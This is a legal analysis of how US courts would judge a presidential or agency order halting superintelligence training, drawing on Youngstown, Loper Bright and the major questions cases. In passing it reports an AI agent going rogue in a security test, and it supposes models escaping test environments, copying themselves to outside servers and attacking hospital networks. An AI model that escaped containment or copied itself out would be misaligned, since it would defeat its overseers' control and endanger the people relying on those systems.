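# How US courts would review an executive order halting superintelligence work

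## What an executive halt is and where its legal force would come from

Superintelligence is AI that exceeds the best human experts in nearly every field. It remains hypothetical, but some members of Congress want to ban it before anyone builds it. A president who agreed with them might not want to wait for a new law and could turn instead to an executive halt. An executive halt is an order by the president or an agency, based on existing law, that stops the training, release or use of AI systems. Training is the long computation by which a developer produces a model from data.

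An executive halt would rest mainly on three existing statutes that Congress wrote for other purposes. The Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA) lets the president direct private industry for national defense. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president control transactions in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest during a declared emergency. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department its main authority over exports of civilian technology with military uses. AI companies could challenge a halt in federal court, where judges would first ask where the president or the agency got the power to order it.

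### Statutes, executive orders and agency actions

A statute is a law that both houses of Congress pass and the president signs, or that Congress passes again over his veto. It can bind anyone in the country. An executive order is a written instruction from the president to executive branch officials, who must follow it if it is lawful. A private company is not part of the executive branch, so the president can bind it only where a statute or the Constitution gives him power over what the company is doing.

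An agency action is what a department or agency does with the powers Congress has given it, such as issuing a regulation, refusing a licence or sending one firm a letter with instructions. Statutes, executive orders and agency actions usually form a chain. Congress passes a statute that gives a power to the president or a cabinet secretary, the president signs an order telling the secretary to use it, and the secretary issues the document that the company receives. If the statute does not cover the case, the secretary's document has no legal force unless the Constitution gives the president the missing power.

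A president needs no such chain to instruct his own staff. On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), directing federal departments and agencies to use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The order did not bind anyone outside the executive branch. Governor Gavin Newsom told California's agencies to keep the old term, and Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would keep it too, Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

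The renaming could easily confuse someone reading a future halt, because "Super Intelligence" in a federal document does not mean superintelligence. The one-word spelling, which the industry generally uses, still means AI more capable than the best human experts. Trump's order instead gives the two-word term the definition of AI that Congress enacted in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code. It covers any machine-based system, including a spam filter, that pursues objectives set by humans and makes predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting its surroundings. Dickey, in *AI by any other name*, explains that the order applies only to non-statutory documents such as websites, reports and correspondence, and that agencies need not rewrite existing regulations or contracts. Trump also gave his science and technology assistant 60 days, until 28 November, to propose legislative language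 on a federal definition of the new term. Unless Congress adopts a narrower definition, an official who banned "Super Intelligence" training and relied on the borrowed one would ban most of machine learning.

### The steel seizure case

The leading case on presidential orders to private industry is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). In late 1951, while American troops were fighting in Korea, the steel companies and their workers disagreed over the terms of new labor contracts. Federal mediators failed to settle the dispute, and President Harry Truman referred it to the Wage Stabilization Board that December. The Board also failed to settle it. On 4 April 1952, the steelworkers' union called a nationwide strike to begin at 12:01 a.m. on 9 April.

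Truman believed a stoppage would immediately endanger national defense, since almost every weapon required steel. A few hours before the deadline, he signed Executive Order 10340, directing Secretary of Commerce Charles Sawyer to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Sawyer made the companies' presidents his operating managers. Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next morning and wrote again twelve days later, but Congress took no action.

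The companies obeyed under protest and sued. The government's lawyers defended the seizure as an exercise of "inherent power", meaning power that comes with the president's office itself, and did not claim that any statute authorized it. Two statutes, including the DPA, then less than two years old, let the president take property on certain conditions. But the lawyers admitted that Truman had not met them, and called the DPA's procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. They also argued that the companies did not need an injunction, because they could claim compensation later if the seizure proved unlawful.

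A district judge rejected these arguments on 30 April and barred Sawyer from continuing the seizure. The court of appeals suspended the judge's order the same day. The Supreme Court heard the case on 12 and 13 May and ruled for the companies on 2 June, by six votes to three, eight weeks after the seizure began. The Court doubted that the companies could recover compensation for an unlawful taking, and it thought much of the damage would be hard or impossible to measure.

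Justice Hugo Black's opinion for the Court held that Truman needed authority for the order from either a statute or the Constitution. No statute authorized the order, and in 1947 Congress had rejected an amendment that would have allowed seizures of this kind in emergencies. The only other possible source was Article II of the Constitution, under which the president holds the executive power, takes care that the laws are faithfully executed, and commands the armed forces.

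Black found no authority for the order in the president's constitutional powers either. He said the military precedents concerned commanders in a theater of war, and that keeping labor disputes from stopping production was a job for lawmakers. He thought the president's duty to carry out the laws refuted the idea that the president could make them. Truman's order looked much like a statute. It gave reasons for a policy, proclaimed the policy as a rule of conduct, and authorized an official to add further rules. Congress could have done all of that. Black added that even if earlier presidents had made seizures without authority from Congress, those seizures could not take away Congress's lawmaking power.

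Justice Black's main objection to Truman's seizure of the steel mills was that a president was making rules for private conduct on his own authority. A ban on training is such a rule. Government lawyers defending a halt would no doubt point out that Truman took over the mills, whereas an official who stops a training run takes possession of nothing, but this distinction would probably be of limited help to them.

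### Jackson's three categories

Five other justices in the majority wrote separately. The opinion that lawyers now cite most is Justice Robert Jackson's. The Robert H. Jackson Center's *The Three-Part Framework, Jackson's Youngstown Opinion* calls it the gold standard for analyzing executive power, and while the center has an obvious interest in its namesake, few lawyers would quarrel with the description. Jackson thought that a president's power varies with what Congress has done about the same subject, and he sorted cases roughly into three groups:

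1. Congress has authorized the act, expressly or by implication. Here the president's authority is at its maximum. Courts presume that the act is valid, and the challenger carries a heavy burden.
2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. The president must rely on his own constitutional powers, in a "zone of twilight" where he and Congress may share authority. Jackson expected the result in such cases to depend more on events than on abstract theory.
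3. The act is incompatible with the express or implied will of Congress. The president's power is then "at its lowest ebb", and a court can uphold the act only by finding that Congress has no control over the matter.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the last group. Congress had already passed laws for seizing plants that failed to fill compulsory government orders, condemning property the government needed, and handling strikes that threatened the whole economy. Truman had chosen a different course that was inconsistent with all three.

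### Where an AI halt would fall

As of early December 2026, no federal statute expressly authorizes the government to stop AI training, and none forbids it from doing so. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in the two chambers. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the secretary of homeland security order the slowdown or shutdown of a system that can cause catastrophic harm, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

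Neither bill has become law. In the first week of December, Giella reported, Sanders was still calling on Congress to act, and *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) still treated a federal AI standard as a possible result of the midterm elections. The executive branch's framework for reviewing new models is voluntary.

A government lawyer would therefore want to argue that Congress has authorized a halt, and would have to find the authorization in an older statute. If the court agreed, the halt would have Jackson's strong presumption of validity. If not, the president might fall back on the zone of twilight, where Congress is silent. But Congress attached conditions to the older statutes, just as it had to the DPA's seizure power in 1952, and a president who ignored those conditions would arguably be acting against Congress's will.

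How a court would treat the pending bills is harder to predict. Congress considered and rejected a seizure power in 1947, which is much stronger evidence of what Congress wants than a bill that has not yet passed. Still, lawyers for the AI companies would ask why members of Congress were drafting a shutdown power in 2026 if the government already had one.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, concluded that the executive would need new legislation to run a licensing scheme for AI models, mainly because of the major questions doctrine. That doctrine requires clear authorization from Congress when the executive claims a power of vast economic and political significance. But Mark and Scher were writing about a permanent system of approvals, and they allowed that emergency powers might cover dangerous AI in a true emergency.

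### Inherent power to meet a sudden threat

Could the president, on his own constitutional authority, order a developer to shut down a model? The question would arise if a model in training had copied itself onto outside computers and begun disabling hospital networks while Congress was out of session and no statute clearly fit. This scenario is less far-fetched than it once was. Rozen (2026) reported in *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* that the Kill Switch bill appeared days after OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had gone rogue during a security test.

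The case for saying yes begins with the opinions in *Youngstown*, which are more favorable to the president than the result. Only Black and Justice William Douglas insisted on specific constitutional or statutory authority, according to an encyclopedia entry on the case, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer 343 U.S. 579 (1952)*. Justice Tom Clark believed that the Constitution gives the president "extensive authority in times of grave and imperative national emergency," and he quoted Abraham Lincoln's question whether it was possible to lose the nation and yet preserve the Constitution. Under Clark's test, a president must follow any specific procedures that Congress has laid down for the type of crisis at hand, and Clark voted against Truman because such procedures existed. Where Congress has laid down none, the president's power depends on the gravity of the situation.

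Justice Harold Burton, also in the majority, distinguished the strike from "an imminent invasion or threatened attack" and left open what a president might do in such a case. Chief Justice Fred Vinson and the two justices who joined his dissent would have upheld the steel seizure. Four justices, the three dissenters and Clark, therefore accepted some presidential power to act in an emergency without a specific statute.

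The runaway model fits their reasoning fairly well. Congress has prescribed no procedure for shutting down an AI system, so Clark's test would depend on how grave the threat is, and a model attacking hospitals looks more like Burton's threatened attack than a labor dispute. Even Jackson would have given the president wide latitude to command the armed forces against the outside world. That might matter if a foreign government were running a stolen copy of the model.

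Jackson nevertheless wrote the best reply, arguing that the framers knew what emergencies were and how easily they become a pretext for seizing power unlawfully. The framers let the government suspend habeas corpus, the right to have a court review one's detention, during rebellion or invasion, but they expressly granted no other extraordinary powers for a crisis. Jackson pointed to Germany's Weimar Constitution, which allowed the president to suspend individual rights when public order was in danger. German governments used that power more than 250 times in 13 years, until Hitler persuaded President Hindenburg to suspend the rights for good.

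Jackson also saw no practical need for an unwritten power, because Congress could grant emergency powers quickly and often had. In 1939 the attorney general listed 99 such grants. Franklin Roosevelt relied on a 1917 statute when he closed the banks in 1933.

Jackson's faith in the speed of Congress is hard to share when it comes to AI. In September 2026, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described a Congress without consensus and a president opposed to regulation. News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) reported that the only measure Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections concerned AI's effect on electricity bills. Jackson had foreseen the problem, warning that "only Congress itself can prevent power from slipping through its fingers."

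Inherent power would probably allow the president to cut off a system that is doing serious damage, for the hours or days it takes to find a statute or go to Congress. Using that power to ban the training of systems that nobody has built would be much harder to justify, because a danger months or years away leaves Congress time to legislate, even if Congress doesn't use it. A president also couldn't appeal to long practice. One of the precedents Clark listed involved more than 250 uses of the same presidential power over 80 years, all with the acquiescence of Congress. Presidents have no comparable history of stopping software development, and when the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026, it used export controls, which are authorized by statute.

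### The broad order and the narrow order

How a court would rule on a halt depends heavily on who issues it, under which law, against whom and for how long. Two hypothetical halts illustrate these differences.

In the broad order, the president cites several old statutes together to ban all superintelligence training in the United States until further notice. In the narrow order, an agency cites one statute and a documented incident to stop named training runs at three named developers for 90 days.

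If the statutes behind the broad order did not support it, the president would be in roughly Truman's position, defending a rule for a whole industry on the Constitution alone. His position would be weaker in one respect, because Truman could point to a strike due to begin within hours. The narrow order responds to a particular incident and has an end date, so it is closer to the emergencies that Clark and Burton had in mind. But an agency has no inherent power of its own. If the one statute behind the order did not support it, the order would fail unless the president adopted it and defended it as an exercise of his own constitutional authority. Later sections test both orders against other parts of the law, beginning with how judges now read statutes.

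## Independent judgment: how courts read statutes after Loper Bright

Congress passed the statutes that might support a halt before anyone was training AI systems like today's, so someone has to decide what their words cover. For 40 years federal judges often left that decision to the agency in charge of the statute, but since June 2024 they have had to make it themselves.

### Chevron's two steps

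The old rule came from *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), a case about air pollution. The Clean Air Act put limits on each "stationary source" of pollution, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had let states treat a group of polluting devices as one source, as though a single bubble enclosed them all. The Supreme Court upheld the EPA's regulation by a method with two steps:

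1. The judge asked whether Congress had directly addressed the precise question. If it had, Congress's answer was final.
2. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the judge had to accept any permissible reading the agency offered, even if the judge would have read the statute differently.

The Court later explained this deference as a presumption that when Congress left a gap in a statute, it meant for the agency to fill it.

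*Chevron* would probably not have saved a halt even when courts still applied it. The Court usually deferred only to regulations that had gone through public notice and comment, or to decisions reached after formal hearings. It also withheld deference on questions of deep economic and political significance. An agency that stopped a training run overnight would have skipped notice and comment, and a nationwide ban on superintelligence training would surely have raised such a question. The end of *Chevron* therefore weakened the legal defense of a halt less than it weakened the defense of, say, clean air rules.

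### What the Court decided in Loper Bright

The Supreme Court case *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* arose after a federal agency required certain fishing boat owners to carry observers and pay for them. The owners argued that the fisheries statute gave the agency no power to make them pay. Two appeals courts found the statute ambiguous and deferred to the agency under *Chevron*. On 28 June 2024, six justices overruled *Chevron* and sent the cases back.

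Chief Justice John Roberts based the decision on section 706 of the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA), the law on how agencies act and how courts review them. Under section 706, the reviewing court "shall decide all relevant questions of law." Roberts also relied on the section's lack of a deferential standard for questions of law. The section has one for an agency's policy choices, which courts may overturn if they are "arbitrary, capricious, [or] an abuse of discretion," and another for its findings of fact after a formal hearing, which need only substantial evidence.

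Roberts also rejected *Chevron*'s presumption that Congress, by leaving a statute ambiguous, meant to let the agency choose its meaning. An ambiguity may only mean that Congress never thought about the question or could not agree on an answer. In extracts reprinted in *Modern Administrative Law, 2026 Supplement* (May and Myers, 2026), Roberts insists that every statute has a single best meaning, which a court must find with the ordinary tools of interpretation. He wrote of an agency's reading that "if it is not the best, it is not permissible." He thought deference least appropriate where the ambiguity concerns the scope of the agency's own power, which a halt would put in dispute.

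Roberts added that a statute's meaning is fixed when Congress enacts it. The DPA can still apply to technology developed after 1950, so it covers data centers if a data center is a "facility" in the 1950 sense of the word. But officials cannot broaden the word's meaning because a new danger has appeared.

Justice Elena Kagan argued in dissent that gaps in statutes often appear years or decades later, over problems the enacting Congress could not have foreseen, and that Congress would rather have experts fill them than judges. She added that the experts answer to a president, who answers to voters. Roberts replied that courts handle technical statutes all the time, with help from the parties' briefs and from the agency itself. For AI, Kagan's argument about expertise is stronger, because few judges could say unaided whether a training run is likely to produce a dangerous system. But an AI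 engineer has no special skill in deciding whether a 1950 statute lets anyone stop the run.

The Court left its earlier *Chevron* rulings in place, so the EPA's bubble regulation is still lawful. Those rulings offer little support for a halt, since none of them approved anything like one.

### Skidmore respect for a new reading of an old statute

Judges must interpret statutes independently, but they may still consider an agency's reading. Under *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), the weight of that reading depends on how thoroughly the agency considered the matter, how sound its reasoning is, and how consistent the reading is with what the agency said before and afterwards. Lawyers call this Skidmore respect, and it gives the agency's view "power to persuade, if lacking power to control." In *Loper Bright*, Roberts added that readings adopted soon after a statute was enacted, and kept ever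 since, may be especially useful.

Suppose the Commerce Department announced in 2027, for the first time, that the DPA lets it stop a training run. A judge would take the department's view seriously if officials had said in 1951 that the Act lets the government shut down private research and their successors had repeated it, because some of those early officials might have helped draft the Act. Officials reading it 77 years after it passed have no such knowledge of what Congress meant. They also could not point to a consistent interpretation, and the developers would argue that the government claimed the power only when it wanted to use it. The department's position would be even weaker if it had spent the previous years telling developers that cooperation was voluntary.

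The Court has already treated this kind of silence as evidence against a president's claim of power. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), it held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) does not authorize tariffs. No president had read the statute as granting a tariff power in nearly half a century, and the majority called this "strong evidence that it does not exist," in the text that May and Myers reprint.

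The department could do better on the other factors. Roberts wrote that an agency's reading may be especially informative where it rests on facts within the agency's expertise, such as what a training run consumes or how its operators control it. Courts would give more respect to a careful legal memorandum with a technical appendix than to a two-page letter. But such a memorandum takes time, and an official acting three days after an incident would probably have to choose between speed and thoroughness. Mark and Scher warn that agency procedure may already be too slow for the pace of AI.

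### Choices that Congress leaves to the executive

Defenders of a halt will find more help in Roberts's discussion of discretion. He accepted that the best reading of a statute may be that Congress left a choice to the executive. He gave three examples: statutes that expressly let an agency define a term, statutes that let it fill in the details of a scheme, and statutes that use a flexible word, such as "appropriate" or "reasonable", that leaves the agency room to judge.

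Where Congress has made such a grant, the court still reads the statute for itself, but only to set the limits of the agency's discretion. It checks that the grant is constitutional, identifies its boundaries, and makes sure that the agency reasoned properly within them, but it does not remake the agency's choice. *Chevron* never governed this kind of discretion, as the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *After Chevron* (2024) points out, so overruling it did not reduce that discretion. CAELP's *Administrative Law After Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), written for environmental lawyers, likewise advises that courts should not replace an agency's reasonable, well-supported choices with their own.

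This matters for a halt because statutes about defense and emergencies tend to give the president wide discretion. The DPA lets him allocate resources as he deems "necessary or appropriate" for national defense, and Roberts gives "appropriate" as one of his two examples of a flexible word.

How far the principle goes is uncertain. The cases Roberts cited for it offer much less guidance than lawyers had hoped, according to a post on Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog. One of them, *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), could weaken the government's position. The EPA had to decide whether regulating power plants was "appropriate and necessary", and did so without considering cost. The Court ruled against the agency because it thought no reasonable judgment about what is appropriate could ignore cost altogether. An agency that stopped a training run worth billions of dollars would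 be wise to show that it had weighed the loss.

### A word and a finding

Most challenges to a halt would dispute both what the statute means and whether the danger was real, and judges would treat these two questions very differently.

Suppose the Commerce Department, citing the DPA's power to "allocate" facilities, orders a developer to leave a data center idle. The developer argues that allocating a facility means sharing it out among users, which this order does not do. The department replies that deciding who may use a facility includes deciding that nobody may. The judge would consult dictionaries, the surrounding words, the rest of the Act and its history, and choose the better reading. If the department's reading were reasonable but slightly less convincing than the developer's, the department would lose. Under *Chevron*, it would have won if the case had met the conditions for deference.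 Evidence that the developer's model is dangerous would not help the department, because it would not change what "allocate" means.

Suppose instead that the dispute is about a finding. A court has already held that the DPA allows such an order when an official finds it necessary for national defense. The department finds it necessary because an early version of the model broke out of a test environment and copied itself to an outside server. The developer says that a badly configured test caused the escape and that its engineers have since fixed the fault. The judge would ask whether the department had evidence, whether it addressed the developer's explanation, and whether stopping the run was a sensible response to what it found. A judge who thought the developer was right could still uphold the order if a reasonable official could have concluded otherwise.

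The government will therefore argue that a case is about factual findings, and the developers will argue that it is about what the statute means. The judge decides which it is, because whether Congress left a choice to the executive is a question of law.

### The Anthropic supply-chain case

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, faced both kinds of dispute in a case about AI. In March 2026 the Department of War excluded Claude, Anthropic's AI model, from its supply chain after the company refused to lift its contractual bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided on 25 September, two of the three judges upheld the exclusion.

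The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 let the secretary exclude a supplier after determining that exclusion was "necessary to protect national security" by reducing supply chain risk, and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. Congress defined supply chain risk as the risk that a person may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product so as to "deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" its operation. Anthropic argued that the definition covers only people with hostile intentions.

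The majority decided for itself that "manipulate" means to "skillfully arrange, operate, or control", with no bad motive needed, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA, a trade association, had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, and its article sharply criticizes the ruling. But the majority said it owed the department "more deference" on assessments of national security. It found ample support for the department's conclusion because Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from performing tasks that government users requested.

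Judge Karen Henderson dissented only over the definition of "manipulate." She read the Act as aimed at deliberate subversion by deceptive means and warned that, under the majority's reading, any contractor willing to enforce its own license terms becomes a risk. The disagreement shows how much can depend on the definition of one word, even when a statute leaves the finding to an official. Because the majority read "manipulate" to cover openly declared restrictions, the department had little left to prove. Under Henderson's reading, it would have had to show that the company was deceptive even though its restrictions were in the contract.

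The ruling may not last. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) faults the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to different threats. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to grant the request, because it has reversed panel rulings that had favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

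Even if the ruling stands, it may not apply to a halt. The department was choosing what to buy for its own use, and courts have good reason to let the military pick its suppliers. An agency that stops a training run is telling a private company what it may do with its own computers. Courts also don't accept every claim about security. CCIA notes that in August, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in Northern California ruled for Anthropic on a parallel designation under a different statute and called the government's case an "empty invocation of national security." The department had kept seeking a contract with the company it described as a danger. A president who halted a model while his own agencies were buying it would face the same difficulty.

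### When the president acts personally

*Loper Bright* interprets the APA, which does not cover the president. A government lawyer could therefore argue that the courts' duty of independent judgment does not apply when the president himself interprets a statute and signs the order.

This argument would probably fail in a dispute over what a statute's words mean. Roberts began his opinion in *Loper Bright* with Article III of the Constitution, which gives judges the power to decide cases, and with the 1803 rule that courts say what the law is. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote separately that *Chevron* deference violated the Constitution as well as the APA. In *Learning Resources*, the Court interpreted a statute that the president himself had invoked. The majority determined the meaning of "regulate" from its ordinary use, the verbs around it and Congress's practice in other laws. In a part of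 the opinion that did not win a majority, Roberts claimed no special competence in economics or foreign affairs, only the role that Article III gives judges.

A president also cannot restore Chevron deference by telling an agency what its statute means. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s AI Order Is More Bark than Bite* (2025) made this point about the December 2025 order against state AI laws.

Courts, however, scrutinize a president's factual findings less than an agency's. Under the APA, a judge asks whether an agency had evidence for its decision and dealt with objections. A president who personally finds that a training run threatens the country does not have to pass that test. In *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), the Supreme Court refused to review a president's decision to close a naval shipyard, because the statute left the decision to his discretion. A developer could still argue that the statute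 did not allow the order, or that the order violated the Constitution, but would struggle to argue that the president had weighed the evidence badly.

Presidents seldom carry out such orders alone, though. If the secretary of commerce sends the developer a letter, that letter is an agency action, which the developer can challenge under the APA. The law is less settled on how closely a judge would then examine any presidential finding the letter relies on.

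### The narrow order and the broad order

In the narrow order, an agency relies on one statute, so a judge has one text to interpret. If that statute allows the government to stop a training run, the agency is in a good position, because a documented incident, three named developers and a 90-day limit are signs of a reasoned decision. The developers would look for gaps in the record. If the incident happened at one company, they would ask why the agency stopped the other two and whether disconnecting the runs from the internet would have been enough. The agency can prepare for these questions, but if the court finds that the statute does not authorize the order, more evidence would not change the outcome.

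The broad order is weaker on the law. A judge would read each statute the president cites separately, so citing several together would not create a power that none of them grants alone. Each has its own conditions, and the president's discretion to decide what is "appropriate" under the DPA does not loosen the terms of IEEPA or the export statute. The statutes could support a nationwide ban only if each validly covered some of the training and together they covered all of it. The president would also be the first to read any of them as authorizing a ban on training. A court would review his finding that superintelligence endangers the country more deferentially than an agency's, but only if it first agreed that one of the statutes lets him ban training based on that finding.

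## What makes a question major, and whether an AI halt is one

After *Loper Bright*, the government normally wins a dispute over a statute's meaning if its reading is the best one. Where the major questions doctrine applies, the government needs clear authorization from Congress, and a plausible reading of a vague phrase is not enough. Lawyers defending a halt would therefore want to show that the order raises no major question.

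### Five cases that the executive lost

The Supreme Court first used the phrase "major questions doctrine" in a majority opinion in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The opinion relied on several earlier rulings, including ones on tobacco (*FDA v. Brown & Williamson*, 2000), evictions during the COVID-19 pandemic (*Alabama Assn. of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Servs.*, 2021), and vaccination (*NFIB v. OSHA*, 2022). The Court applied the doctrine again in *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), about student debt. The executive lost all five cases.

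| Case | Power claimed | Text relied on | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Brown & Williamson* | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could regulate tobacco products, and even ban them | Authority over "drugs" and "devices" in a 1938 act | The whole tobacco industry |
| *Alabama Assn. of Realtors* | The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) could stop landlords from evicting tenants | A 1944 power to make regulations "necessary" to stop disease from spreading between states | At least 80% of the country, 6 to 17 million tenants at risk, nearly $50 billion in federal rental aid |
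| *NFIB v. OSHA* | The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) could require workers to be vaccinated or tested weekly | A 1970 power over hazards at work | 84 million people |
| *West Virginia* | The EPA could set emission limits that moved electricity generation away from coal | A 1970 power to identify the "best system of emission reduction" | Coal's share of electricity down from 38% to 27% by 2030, and a projected loss of at least $1 trillion in GDP by 2040 |
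| *Nebraska* | The secretary of education could cancel student debt | A 2003 power to "waive or modify" student aid rules in a national emergency | 43 million borrowers, $430 billion |

The FDA had a respectable textual argument, since nicotine fits a broad definition of a drug. But the same act required the agency to ensure that the products it regulated were safe, and no cigarette is safe, so the FDA would have had to ban tobacco or change what it meant by "safe". Congress had also passed separate tobacco laws that gave the FDA no role, and the agency had said for decades that it had no power over cigarettes. The Court concluded that Congress would not have handed over such a decision "in so cryptic a fashion."

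In the eviction case, Congress let its own 120-day moratorium expire in July 2020, and the CDC then issued a broader one. The statute the CDC relied on listed inspection, fumigation, pest extermination and the destruction of contaminated articles, along with "other measures". The Supreme Court thought these examples showed that Congress meant measures that attack the disease directly. An eviction spreads disease between states only if the tenant moves to another state while infected. The justices also asked what the CDC could not do under its reading of the law, and whether it could order free grocery delivery or free high-speed internet.

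OSHA lost for similar reasons. In half a century it had never used its authority over workplace hazards to adopt a broad public health rule, and the Court thought such a rule was outside the agency's expertise.

*West Virginia* concerned the Clean Power Plan of 2015. The EPA had always set limits under the relevant section based on how much cleaner a plant could run with better equipment or practices. The plan's limits were so strict that no existing coal plant could meet them that way. To comply, an owner had to generate less power, pay for cleaner generation elsewhere or buy credits. The EPA had used the section only a handful of times since 1970, and Congress had repeatedly declined to create a similar trading scheme for carbon.

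The education secretary's earlier "modifications" had been small, such as reducing the number of tax forms borrowers had to file. The law already allowed canceling debts in a few situations, including death, disability and bankruptcy. The new plan covered 98.5% of borrowers. The majority held that "modify" means to make modest changes, and this reading was enough to decide the case. Davis Polk, a law firm, points out that the Court described the doctrine as one of several grounds for its conclusion.

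### Is size enough?

Four signs recur in these cases. The stakes are vast, whether in money, people affected or political controversy. The executive claims a power that nobody had previously found in an old statute. The power would give an agency a new role or turn the statute into a different kind of scheme. And Congress has considered the same measure, or a similar one, without adopting it.

The justices disagree about how these signs fit together. Justice Neil Gorsuch, in a separate opinion in *West Virginia* that only Justice Samuel Alito joined, treated significance alone as enough to trigger the doctrine. He listed three triggers: a matter of great political significance, power to regulate a significant part of the economy or require billions of dollars in private spending, and intrusion into an area that belongs to state law. He considered the age of the statute and the novelty of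 the agency's reading at a second stage, when the judge asks whether Congress clearly gave the power. Under his approach, the doctrine could therefore apply even to an agency working in its usual field.

Justice Kagan, dissenting, denied that the size of the question had decided any of the earlier cases. Congress routinely gives agencies important decisions, she wrote, often in broad language. She argued that the agencies lost because they had acted outside their expertise and because their readings conflicted with the rest of the statute. In her view, the future of the tobacco industry was outside the FDA's expertise, and the agency could not have decided it without contradicting its duty to ensure safety. Gorsuch replied with examples of agencies that had lost in their own fields, including a workplace safety agency that regulated carcinogens on the job.

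Roberts's majority opinion did not settle whether one sign is enough. It refers to both the "history and the breadth" of the claimed power and its "economic and political significance", but the Court found every sign present and so did not need to decide. A Cato Institute article, *West Virginia v. EPA: Some Answers About Major Questions*, criticizes the opinion for giving lower courts little guidance. Justice Amy Coney Barrett later offered a milder version of the doctrine in *Nebraska*. According to SCOTUSblog, a news site about the Court, she sees it as a tool for finding "the text's most natural interpretation" with the help of common sense. On that view, a decision's importance makes a judge doubt that Congress delegated it in passing, but does not trigger a separate test.

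The five cases fit the description in Kagan's dissent well. None involved an agency doing a familiar thing on a very large scale. It would be unwise for a developer challenging a halt to rely on its economic cost alone, or for a government lawyer to assume that a cheap order is safe from a major-questions challenge.

### The economic size of a halt

Mark and Scher cite a figure of more than $100 billion for private investment in AI in 2024, and the sums have grown quickly since. Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, and its closing share price that day valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). That valuation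 is about four times the debt at issue in *Nebraska* and 35 times the rental aid in the eviction case.

These comparisons make the developers' argument look stronger than it is. The figure in *Nebraska* was the amount of debt the secretary would have cancelled, but a company's market value doesn't measure what it would lose by stopping its training runs. Anthropic could keep selling its existing models during a halt and use its data centers to serve customers. Some of the loss would be a delay in future income.

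Even so, a nationwide ban would probably cost enough to count as major. If it reduced Anthropic's value by a tenth, the company's shareholders would lose about $175 billion, more than three times the rental aid. Other developers, chipmakers and data center builders would also lose money. A court would not need a precise total. In the eviction case, the parties disagreed about the burden on landlords, and the Court used the money Congress had set aside for rental assistance as a reasonable proxy.

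The order's economic cost would depend heavily on how the president defined the banned activity. A ban on every training run above a certain amount of computing power might stop the next model at every leading company. If the order instead banned only runs likely to produce a system better than the best human experts in nearly every field, it might stop very little at first, because nobody could say with confidence which runs those were. The government could then argue that the order would cost little, but it would have to explain how a developer was supposed to obey it.

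Political significance is easier to show. Some members of Congress have proposed banning superintelligence, and others want a federal shutdown power. In *NFIB v. OSHA*, Gorsuch thought it mattered that Congress and state legislatures were debating vaccine mandates when OSHA imposed one. Faegre Drinker (2023), another law firm, notes that the Court in *Nebraska* likewise stressed the fierce debate over student debt. Developers could make much the same argument about the debate over AI.

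Gorsuch's third trigger, intrusion on state law, would help challengers less. The eviction moratorium overrode landlord-tenant law, which states have always controlled. States have no comparable history of regulating AI model training, and a federal halt would leave most of their laws unchanged.

### A new power in an old statute

No president has stopped a training run under the Defense Production Act or the emergency powers statute. The developers would quote Justice Felix Frankfurter, whom the Supreme Court quoted in *West Virginia*. He wrote that if the officials most likely to use a power have never claimed it, that is evidence about whether Congress granted it.

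The government can fairly answer that officials could not have stopped training runs in 1950 or 1977, when there were none to stop. An agency's failure to use a power is much weaker evidence against that power when the occasion for it has only just arisen than when the agency had reason to use it all along, as the FDA did with cigarettes. Gorsuch himself accepted that an old statute can apply to a situation Congress did not foresee.

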